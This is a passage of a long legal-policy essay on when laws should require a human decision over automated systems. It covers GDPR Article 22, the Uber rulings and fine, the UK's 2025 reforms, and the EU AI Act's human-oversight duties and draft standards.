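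Supporters of ranking can answer that agencies already make such comparisons when they allocate staff, and that publishing the points at least lets voters object. They can also set a floor, so that decisions about liberty, for example, always go to the top level regardless of the other answers on the questionnaire. Colorado uses a presumption for decisions about basic needs. A floor is a short list added to a ranking, so it brings back the drafting problems of lists, but only for a few kinds of decision that legislators can name with some confidence.

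Rare disasters are also hard to rank by expected cost. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 billion euros of damage has an expected cost of 10,000 euros a year, the same as a thousand wrongful fines of 10 euros each year. Few regulators would give the two the same priority. An agency can refund the fines and study the errors behind them, while a large enough disaster leaves nobody able to pay for the damage. The small probability is also the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is a million euros a year. An agency that has just bought a new model has nothing comparable to the decades of records on pump and valve failures that nuclear analysts can use to estimate such chances.

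The NRC assesses an action's importance for core damage separately from its importance for a large early release of radioactivity. A legislator could likewise rate catastrophes on a separate scale and rank each decision by the higher of its two ratings. This would protect against rare events without occupying every reviewer, provided that someone limits what counts as a possible catastrophe, since a department could imagine one in almost any system.

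### Whether a decision can be undone

Reversibility looks like a simpler criterion. If an agency can correct a mistake later, a person can review the decision afterwards, so only irreversible decisions need review beforehand. Albert and Brown used this reasoning when they proposed sampling credit decisions after they are made. Drafters can also use reversibility to specify when the human must act, which they can't do with a severity score.

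But a right of appeal is weak evidence that mistakes are actually undone, which is what matters. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 appeal and 15 win. For the other 85, the decision was irreversible in practice. Similarly, many people never disputed Robodebt's demands. Delay matters too, because a refund two years later doesn't give a tenant back the flat they lost because they lacked the money.

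A drafter could meet these objections by counting a decision as reversible only if the agency looks for its own errors, corrects them within a fixed number of days and compensates the person for what they lost in the meantime. Few benefit refusals would qualify at present, so the definition would also give agencies a reason to improve how they correct errors.

Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to require a human decision. A market trader who is refused a stall for one Saturday can't get that day back, but few people would require an official to make the decision for that reason. Canada includes reversibility and duration among the 20 questions on impact. This avoids requiring an official in cases like the market stall, but an irreversible decision can still be rated Level II. A stricter rule would require a human wherever a decision is both serious and hard to undo. This would suit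 AI agents, whose actions range from reading a file to deleting it.

### Small decisions that add up

Ranking decisions individually will tend to miss harm that adds up from many small amounts. Robodebt's unlawful claims averaged about 4,000 Australian dollars a person. An official ranking one such debt might have called it moderate and reversible, but together the claims came to 1.76 billion dollars.

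The usual response is to rank the whole scheme rather than each decision. In Canada, a department scores each system as a whole, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises reassessing a system more often if it handles many cases or affects many people. The drawback is that all of a system's decisions then share one level, however different they are. The immigration department dealt with this by having its software send unusual files to an officer, which works as long as the software identifies them.

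Scoring whole systems also tempts departments to split them. A department could separately assess a program that flags claims, another that calculates debts and a third that sends letters, and find each harmless. The NRC's screening process guards against this by considering the whole modification, including both equipment and human actions, before any single action. A drafter could do the same by requiring one assessment for everything that contributes to the same decision.

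Small risks can also add up over time. When a plant makes a temporary change, the NRC's method adds up the extra risk over the time the change will last. An increase of 4 in 100,000 a year, kept for three months, adds 1 in 100,000. A ceiling on the total would prevent a company from extending a "temporary" arrangement indefinitely by arguing that each month adds little. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that suspends human review during a backlog.

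Small harms can also add up for one person. In the warehouse, each written warning is minor, but the third leads to dismissal. A benefits claimant may lose 40 euros to one program, 60 to another and 100 to a third in the same month, with no single deduction large enough to require a human decision. A rule could require a person to decide once a claimant's total losses pass 150 euros, or once a worker has received a second warning. This is easy for the warehouse, because one employer keeps all the records. A government would have to link each claimant's records across its agencies, and a plan to link records in this way caused the SAFARI scandal in France.

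## Requiring that human involvement be meaningful

Lists, the discretion test and rankings all require someone to sort decisions before anyone makes them. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves most of that sorting until later, which makes it a standard in Kaplow's terms. It restricts any important decision about a person that software makes alone, in any field, and regulators add that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful.

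A standard like this can cover people whom a list would miss. California's SB 947 might not cover Mr Diallo, whose contract a computer system ended. Article 22 probably would, because no person decided to end his contract and he lost his job. It also protects borrowers, tenants, students and contractors who drive for an app, without legislators having had to name them.

A requirement that human involvement be meaningful is also harder to satisfy with a signature. If a rule only requires a manager to open each file for five minutes, she can comply without reading it. To show that her involvement was meaningful, the company has to show that she looked at the case and could have changed the result. The company designed the process, so it is better placed than a legislator to know what a real review of its decisions would take.

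### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An organisation must have made a decision about someone, it must have relied "solely" on automated processing, and the result must have legal effects on that person or affect her "similarly significantly". A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example when an agency refuses a benefit. The other kind of effect is vaguer. Most targeted advertising doesn't qualify, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples that do: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

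Most disputes concern the word "solely". In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities shared Bygrave's view that a token review doesn't count. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. They also read the Article as a prohibition, which binds a company even if nobody complains, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed.

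The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. An employer can rarely rely on consent, because a worker who fears for her job isn't free to refuse. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

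Article 22 doesn't apply if a human meaningfully reviews the case before the decision. If a human steps in only afterwards, because the person affected asked, the decision was still automated, and the company needs to meet one of the article's exceptions.

People can't contest a decision they don't understand, so the GDPR also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing ten euros a month. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to withhold something as a trade secret, it must submit the matter to a regulator or court to decide.

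### A credit score as the decision

The Court's most important judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

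On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice worried that if only the refusal counted as the decision, applicants would lack protection. They could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to give one.

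This makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person at the end of the process. If a loan officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the agency's score, her signature doesn't stop the score from counting as the agency's automated decision. But the same score could now be a decision at one bank and not at another, depending on how each uses it, which SCHUFA can't observe. "Draws strongly" also has to be measured somehow, like "primarily" in SB 947.

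The judgment also led Dutch finance ministers to doubt whether the tax service could lawfully use software to select tax returns and benefit claims for checking. They asked the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to interpret Article 22, and it replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The difficulty is that no person chooses which claims to check, although an official decides each claim the software selects. Being selected may delay a family's money by months, even if the official approves the claim.

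### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam appeal court

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers in the UK and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said a specialist team had examined the cases before anyone lost an account, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

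The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not explained what qualifications its staff had or shown that any of them had spoken to the drivers. The court concluded that the team's role was little more than symbolic, so the decisions were automated. It also ordered the companies to explain how they used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares, including the fraud scores that Ola gave its drivers.

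These rulings are the clearest application of the word "meaningful" to real reviewers. The court asked for evidence that the staff were competent and had contact with the person affected, and it held the lack of evidence against the company. This test didn't require the court to find out what the staff were thinking, and it is specific enough for a human resources department to base a procedure on.

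The drivers mainly won information. One of them, a Mr Iftimie, had obtained data from Uber but could learn little from it about why the company had acted against him. According to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court*, the case ended with a settlement in which Uber apologised and admitted a mistake. Another Dutch ruling found that Uber had still told two of the drivers nothing about the automated flags that triggered the reviews of their accounts.

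In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a class action filed in the Netherlands and published by Rechtspraak, the claimants argue that Uber also breaks the prohibition each time its system chooses which driver to offer a ride. Adding reviewers would not solve this, because no person could meaningfully consider every offer in the time a passenger is willing to wait. If the claim succeeds, Uber will have to fit its system into one of the three exceptions.

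### The fine of 825 million euros

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020. Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, for instance for taking a detour that raised the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low.

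The authority found that no human had reviewed these deactivations, not that reviewers had been careless or rushed. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in the authority's statement that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", as quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

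Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority set the fine at 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of about 44.5 billion euros, below the maximum of 4%.

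Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The appeal could well change the outcome. Courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land.

The fine shows that a regulator will act when software cuts off someone's income with nobody involved, even for a short time, but it gives little guidance on how much involvement is enough. That could change if the appeal focuses on the permanent removals, because a court would have to examine the human review that Uber says took place. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) notes that the authority had not yet published its full decision or said whether Uber had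 relied on any of the exceptions.

Uber's drivers in the EU should soon depend less on Article 22. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the platform work directive into national law. The directive requires a human to decide on suspensions. It also requires platforms to give reasons and, as a rule, to answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.

### The EU's proposed reform

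Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. It would turn the Article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also widen the contract exception by stating that a company may decide by software alone even if a human could have made the same decision.

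The second change matters more. If a company can rely on the contract exception only where no human could make the decision, a bank can hardly ever use it for loans, because bank clerks decided on loans for centuries. Under the Commission's text, a bank could automate its refusals and provide a human only to applicants who ask for one.

Member states were divided. The first compromise draft in the Council, where their governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the deletion. By 21 May the contract point was back. The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the language of a right but repeated that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. It added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least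 intrusive one.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft specifies what makes human involvement meaningful.

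### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Commission proposes. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now let software alone make significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. They need a special exception only if the decision relies on sensitive data. If the warehouse software counts sick days, for example, it uses health data, so the stricter conditions apply.

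In return, organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which puts into statute what EU regulators had added by interpretation. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count, so they could turn the standard into a set of rules without a new Act.

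The best argument for the change is that the old prohibition protected people less than it seemed to. A company could often avoid the prohibition by asking applicants to consent to terms that few of them read, or by having an employee nominally oversee the software. If the law permits automation openly, companies have less reason to disguise it, and people at least learn that the decision was automated.

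Under this system, however, nobody checks a decision unless the person affected asks. Schwemer and Koivisto point out on Verfassungsblog that a legal requirement for human review at the complaint stage implies that everything before it may be automated. They doubt that review can undo harm already done. Many people will also never ask for a review. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, although Dutch law has contained that right for years.

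On 31 March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It covers how an organisation can tell whether the articles apply to a decision, what counts as human intervention and how to let people contest a result. The ICO will use the guidance to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In earlier guidance on AI, the ICO told reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation against other factors and not to apply it routinely.

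In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called existing protections "patchy and confused" and listed the limits of human oversight among their problems. It had heard of software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also found that people are often unaware that AI affects them, which undermines any safeguard they must request. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm, because developers can currently pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

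Other countries are also adopting a right to review. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator introduced a requirement in 2026 that people be able to contest a decision before a human with authority to reverse it. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by someone able to overrule the machine. Both specify the reviewer's power, which is easier to check than whether her involvement was meaningful, though a reviewer can have that power and never use it.

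### How a little involvement can remove the safeguards

Under both EU and UK law, the person affected by a decision has special rights only if the decision is solely automated. If a human was meaningfully involved, those rights do not apply, however much the human relied on the software. The warehouse could dismiss its forty workers in three ways.

| How the warehouse dismisses | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
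|---|---|---|
| Software sends the letters | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards, if no sensitive data |
| Manager approves forty names in twenty minutes | The same, if anyone establishes that her review was a token one | The same, if anyone establishes that her review was a token one |
| Manager spends fifteen minutes on each file and sometimes refuses | Article 22 does not apply | Articles 22A to 22D do not apply |

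In the third case, a careful manager may still misjudge the picker in the heavy-goods aisle. These articles then give her no right to put her side or demand a review of the decision, although employment law and her general data rights still protect her. If the software alone had dismissed her, she would have had both rights in the UK. In the EU, she would have had them if a contract or consent exception applied, and otherwise the dismissal would have been unlawful.

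The company gains most by operating as in the second row while claiming to operate as in the third. A real review of forty files takes ten hours a week, while a token one takes twenty minutes. The UK reform makes this less tempting, because a company can now automate openly. If eight of the forty workers contest their dismissals and each case takes 45 minutes, open automation would take six hours. But the token review still takes the least time, and it also spares the company from telling workers that software dismissed them.

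Regulators answer that a decision with only a token reviewer is still automated in law, so the company has broken the rules and may owe a large fine. They also argue that a real review takes nothing important away from the worker, because the law's purpose was to have a person consider her case. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that meaningful intervention takes a decision out of Article 22, but insists that the intervention must be more than symbolic.

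That reply is convincing when a reviewer can find the mistake in the file. It is less convincing when only the affected person knows what went wrong, as in the picker's case. The safeguards give that person a right to be heard, whereas a manager can review the decision without hearing from them.

The Dutch authority also tried to make the standard concrete in guidance published in July 2025, after consulting on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidance sets out questions for organisations about people, technology and design, process, and governance, such as whether time pressure or an unclear screen hampers the reviewer. Under the draft, reviewers were expected to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when appropriate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention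 in automated* (2025), reviewers must also consider relevant factors beyond the data the algorithm used. The warehouse manager would therefore have to look at the rota, whereas SB 947 lets her corroborate a dismissal from the scan logs alone. The guidance leaves open what counts as a decision and when it affects someone significantly.

Another reply is that the GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, so a company that can't describe its review risks losing, as Uber did in Amsterdam. But somebody has to bring the case first, and a worker who receives a letter signed by a manager has little reason to suspect that Article 22 applies to her. Enforcement can also be slow. Six years passed between the French drivers' complaint and the fine. Inspectors also need some way to recognise a token review, which is why Colorado, for instance, has tried to define human review by statute.

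Under a law passed in 2024, Australia's workplace tribunal can decide whether a platform removed a worker unfairly, regardless of who or what made the decision. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* describes a delivery rider for Uber Eats whose customer rating fell below 85%. Employees handled his case, but they concentrated on the rating and did not consider his side. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary" and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him. It did not have to decide whether the employees' involvement was meaningful enough for the decision to count as human.

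A legislator could borrow that idea and grant the rights to an explanation, a hearing and a second look whenever software substantially influenced a decision, while still prohibiting only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A company would then gain much less by adding a nominal reviewer, because the worker would keep her rights either way. The European Parliament sought a similar change when it tried and failed to extend the GDPR to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. Employers would object, as they did in California, that software now informs almost everything they do. That is a good reason not to require notice to everyone, but a weaker reason to refuse a hearing to the minority who contest a dismissal or a refused loan.

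## Requiring the capacity to oversee and intervene

Laws such as SB 947 and Article 22 of the GDPR apply when somebody makes a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier, when a company builds the software. It requires high-risk systems to be built so that people can understand them, disregard or override their output, and stop them. It mostly leaves other laws to determine which decisions a person must make.

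A system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it for a sensitive purpose in a field such as employment, education, policing, migration or justice, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. The warehouse's dismissal software falls under employment.

Regulators have good reason to start with the software. A personnel manager can't reject a recommendation if her screen offers only "approve", and only the provider can change the screen. One provider may serve hundreds of employers, so a single redesign helps the reviewers at all of them. An inspector can test a stop function before anyone is harmed. This approach also suits software that acts continuously, such as software that balances an electricity grid, where there may be no separate decision to reserve for a person.

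### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where a risk remains after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore has what Crootof and colleagues call corrective and resilience roles. Article 14 does not require her to meet the worker or give him reasons.

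Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, describe one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The warehouse's supplier could make the software hold each letter until the manager has opened the worker's file, or use the manual to tell employers to have someone read the files. The manual costs much less, but it protects workers only if employers follow it.

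Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What overseers must be able to do | In the warehouse | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The manager knows that the software doesn't record moves between aisles | How much she must understand |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen, or training | Whether awareness changes what she does |
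| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 31 means | What to do if the provider can't explain the score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects a recommendation | How long after a dismissal she can still reverse it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts Monday's run | Which state is safe |

These duties require only that human oversight and intervention be possible. If the supplier provides all five abilities but the manager never rejects a name, neither has breached Article 14.

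The Commission had considered stronger measures in earlier policy papers, which Griesel and Matschak (2025) review in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. A 2020 White Paper listed several possible forms of oversight, including one in which an output would take effect only after a human had reviewed and validated it. A 2021 plan envisaged that AI would never decide alone in law enforcement, migration or asylum. Writing shortly before the Act became law, Griesel and Matschak found it unclear how software whose economic purpose is to decide by itself could meet such demanding oversight requirements.

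### Two people for one identification

Paragraph 5 specifies a precise human decision point for remote biometric identification, in which software compares, for instance, the faces in a camera's view with a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule applies to any action or decision based on the match, so a company can't avoid it by claiming that it relied on the software only a little.

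Suppose a football club's cameras identify a visitor as a banned fan, and two trained people must each confirm the match before a steward turns him away. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the figure stays at one in ten. In practice it will probably fall somewhere between, because both reviewers may see the same blurred picture. Either reviewer can also block a correct match. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, again independently, together they reject almost 10%.

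The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators may therefore remove the safeguard in fields where people especially need it, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions bind them, for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. This also requires a human to decide, but the judge or authority decides whether the police may use the tool and need not examine any match. Police may not take a decision with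 adverse legal effects based "solely" on a match, and the word "solely" raises the same difficulties here as in SB 947.

### What the deployer must do

The manager needs time and standing to use the supplier's "reject" button, and only her employer can give her those. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

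The Act doesn't define competence, authority or support, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so the warehouse still chooses the manager, her workload and her bonus. A regulator could argue that twenty minutes for forty files is not "support", but the Act contains no figure to cite. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who holds a post, but to show authority the warehouse would need something like a written power for the manager to refuse a dismissal without asking her superior.

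Even a conscientious deployer depends on what its provider knows. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment systems. They concentrated on software that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for complying with the Act but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. In that case, the recruiter has to oversee a system whose limits the provider can't fully describe.

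### From the statute to a draft standard

EU legislators left these details out on purpose. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the Act follows the usual pattern of EU product safety law. The statute sets abstract requirements, and industry experts then write voluntary technical standards that make those requirements specific. A company that follows an approved technical standard is presumed to comply with the law. Despite their name, these technical standards are closer to what Kaplow calls rules.

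This division of labour has advantages, because engineers know more about interfaces than legislators do, and a committee can revise a technical standard without a change to the Act. But companies have to guess what "effectively" means until the committee finishes the standard.

The committee has taken much longer than planned. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) resorted to exceptional measures. A new drafting group would speed up the drafting, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next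 version.

The topics grouped with human oversight changed several times within this programme. In February 2026 one draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In March the Serbian standards catalogue listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). By the summer Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covered human oversight alone. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October.

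Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies still had no finished standard to follow. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Parliament and the Council split this law off from the wider Digital Omnibus and passed it quickly, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the warehouse's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives businesses time to understand and implement standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

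Some systems may never have to meet these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the warehouse's supplier launches its product in November 2027 and never substantially modifies it, the manager may never get her "reject" button.

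The new date could still leave providers little time. A related draft, on quality management, failed its first public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The finished standard came out in October. If the oversight draft also needs nine months after its enquiry, it will appear around July 2027, or possibly sooner if national members approve it the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must then check that the standard reflects the law before companies can rely on the presumption. Providers might have less than five months to redesign and test their products.

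Delegating the details also makes them harder for outsiders to influence. The committee's projects are confidential while in progress, and the German edition costs at least 105.20 euros. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent. A union that wants the manager to have fifteen minutes per file could lobby elected members of the European Parliament over the Act, but it needs someone on a committee to get that requirement into the technical standard.

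### What the draft standard covers

The table of contents that DIN published indicates what a provider has to settle before anyone can oversee its system. The provider starts from scenarios in which something goes wrong. A section on "reaction timeframe" follows, presumably because a person can help only if she can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. In the warehouse, the manager has two days to intervene if the software queues its letters on Monday and sends them on Wednesday. She has no time to intervene if it locks workers out as soon as it scores them.

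Another section of the draft covers systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It is likely to be contentious, because Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use and has no express exception for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review is possible however fast the system acts, but because it is asynchronous involvement, in Baum and Laux's term, it mainly protects workers affected by later decisions.

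All three kinds of measure put the person on the loop. The draft's section on biometric identification differs by including technical means to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs", which makes the two reviewers a gate that an output must pass. The same section covers mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, which the football club would need to stop the second reviewer from copying the first.

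The draft also has a section on overload. Suppose a system sends an overseer 30 alerts an hour and she needs three minutes for each. Each hour's alerts then take her 90 minutes, and by the end of an eight-hour shift 80 are waiting. The provider could prevent this backlog by making the system less sensitive, which would hide some errors, or by specifying that deployers need two overseers.

The draft goes further than the Act on automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but the draft has a section on testing for it. For example, a provider might plant known errors in a trial and count how many of the errors people accept.

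The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and the warehouse example shows why they need different software. If the manager disregards a recommendation, she leaves it unused, which requires hardly any programming. If she overrides it, she substitutes her own decision, and the software must stop counting the rejected result against the worker. If she reverses a dismissal that has already taken effect, someone has to restore the worker's login, shifts and pay, so the software needs a connection to the payroll.

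A fourth function brings the system to a safe state. This is easy for the dismissal software, because no letters go out once it is stopped. It is much harder for a program that pays benefits, because stopping it leaves families without money. Its provider might define the safe state as continuing last month's payments until someone finds the fault.

Finally, the draft sets limits on the remaining risk and conditions for leaving oversight measures to deployers. Strict limits could prevent a provider from meeting its duties merely by adding a paragraph to the manual. Deployers get less help with their own duties. The scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. A document that covers both hospital scanners and dismissal software can hardly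 prescribe specific figures such as two days or three minutes. Each provider will have to work out such figures for its own product, and each deployer will have to find the staff.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues have proposed a test for whether a person can do this job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all of them.

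| Condition | Meaning | Closest provision in the AI Act | How the warehouse manager could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She has the means to intervene and reduce the risk | Power to override and stop (Article 14), authority (Article 26) | Her superior reinstates every dismissal she rejects |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and respond to it | Understanding and interpretation (Article 14), competence and training (Article 26) | Her screen doesn't show the rota |
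| Self-control | She is in charge of her own actions and not, say, exhausted or drunk | Support (Article 26), at most | She is in her tenth hour at the screen |
| Fitting intentions | She is motivated to do the job properly | None | Her bonus depends on clearing the list by noon |

Every condition is necessary, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, as it can in Canada's points system. The Act covers causal power and epistemic access in some detail but hardly addresses the other two conditions. A legislator could quite easily add a rule to support fitting intentions, for instance by prohibiting employers from tying an overseer's pay to how many recommendations she approves.

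People can lose the motivation to oversee a system even when nobody has bad incentives. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the model tended to go wrong or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a chance to contribute something of their own. The workshops were small and explored what participants needed, not how many errors they caught, so they provide better evidence about morale than about accuracy.

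In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They doubt that one person watching individual outputs is usually enough, and recommend at least two further layers of oversight. In the warehouse, someone would look for patterns across months of dismissals and have the software corrected, and a compliance officer would make sure that this happened.

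### South Korea and Vietnam

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes two Asian AI laws that came into force before the EU's high-risk duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, prohibits obstructing or disabling the mechanisms people use to oversee and control AI.

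Vietnam's prohibition covers a gap between provider and deployer. An employer that hides the "reject" button to speed up Monday's list would presumably violate it directly, whereas EU law covers that employer through the duty to follow the provider's instructions. The Forum's article suggests that a company might also break Vietnamese law by letting its staff's judgment weaken through over-reliance on AI. That seems a stretch, because staff who rely too much on AI have not disabled any mechanism.

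### A capacity that nobody uses

Critics can object that a law of this kind requires only the capacity to oversee and intervene, which the warehouse may never use. The arrangement may even do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

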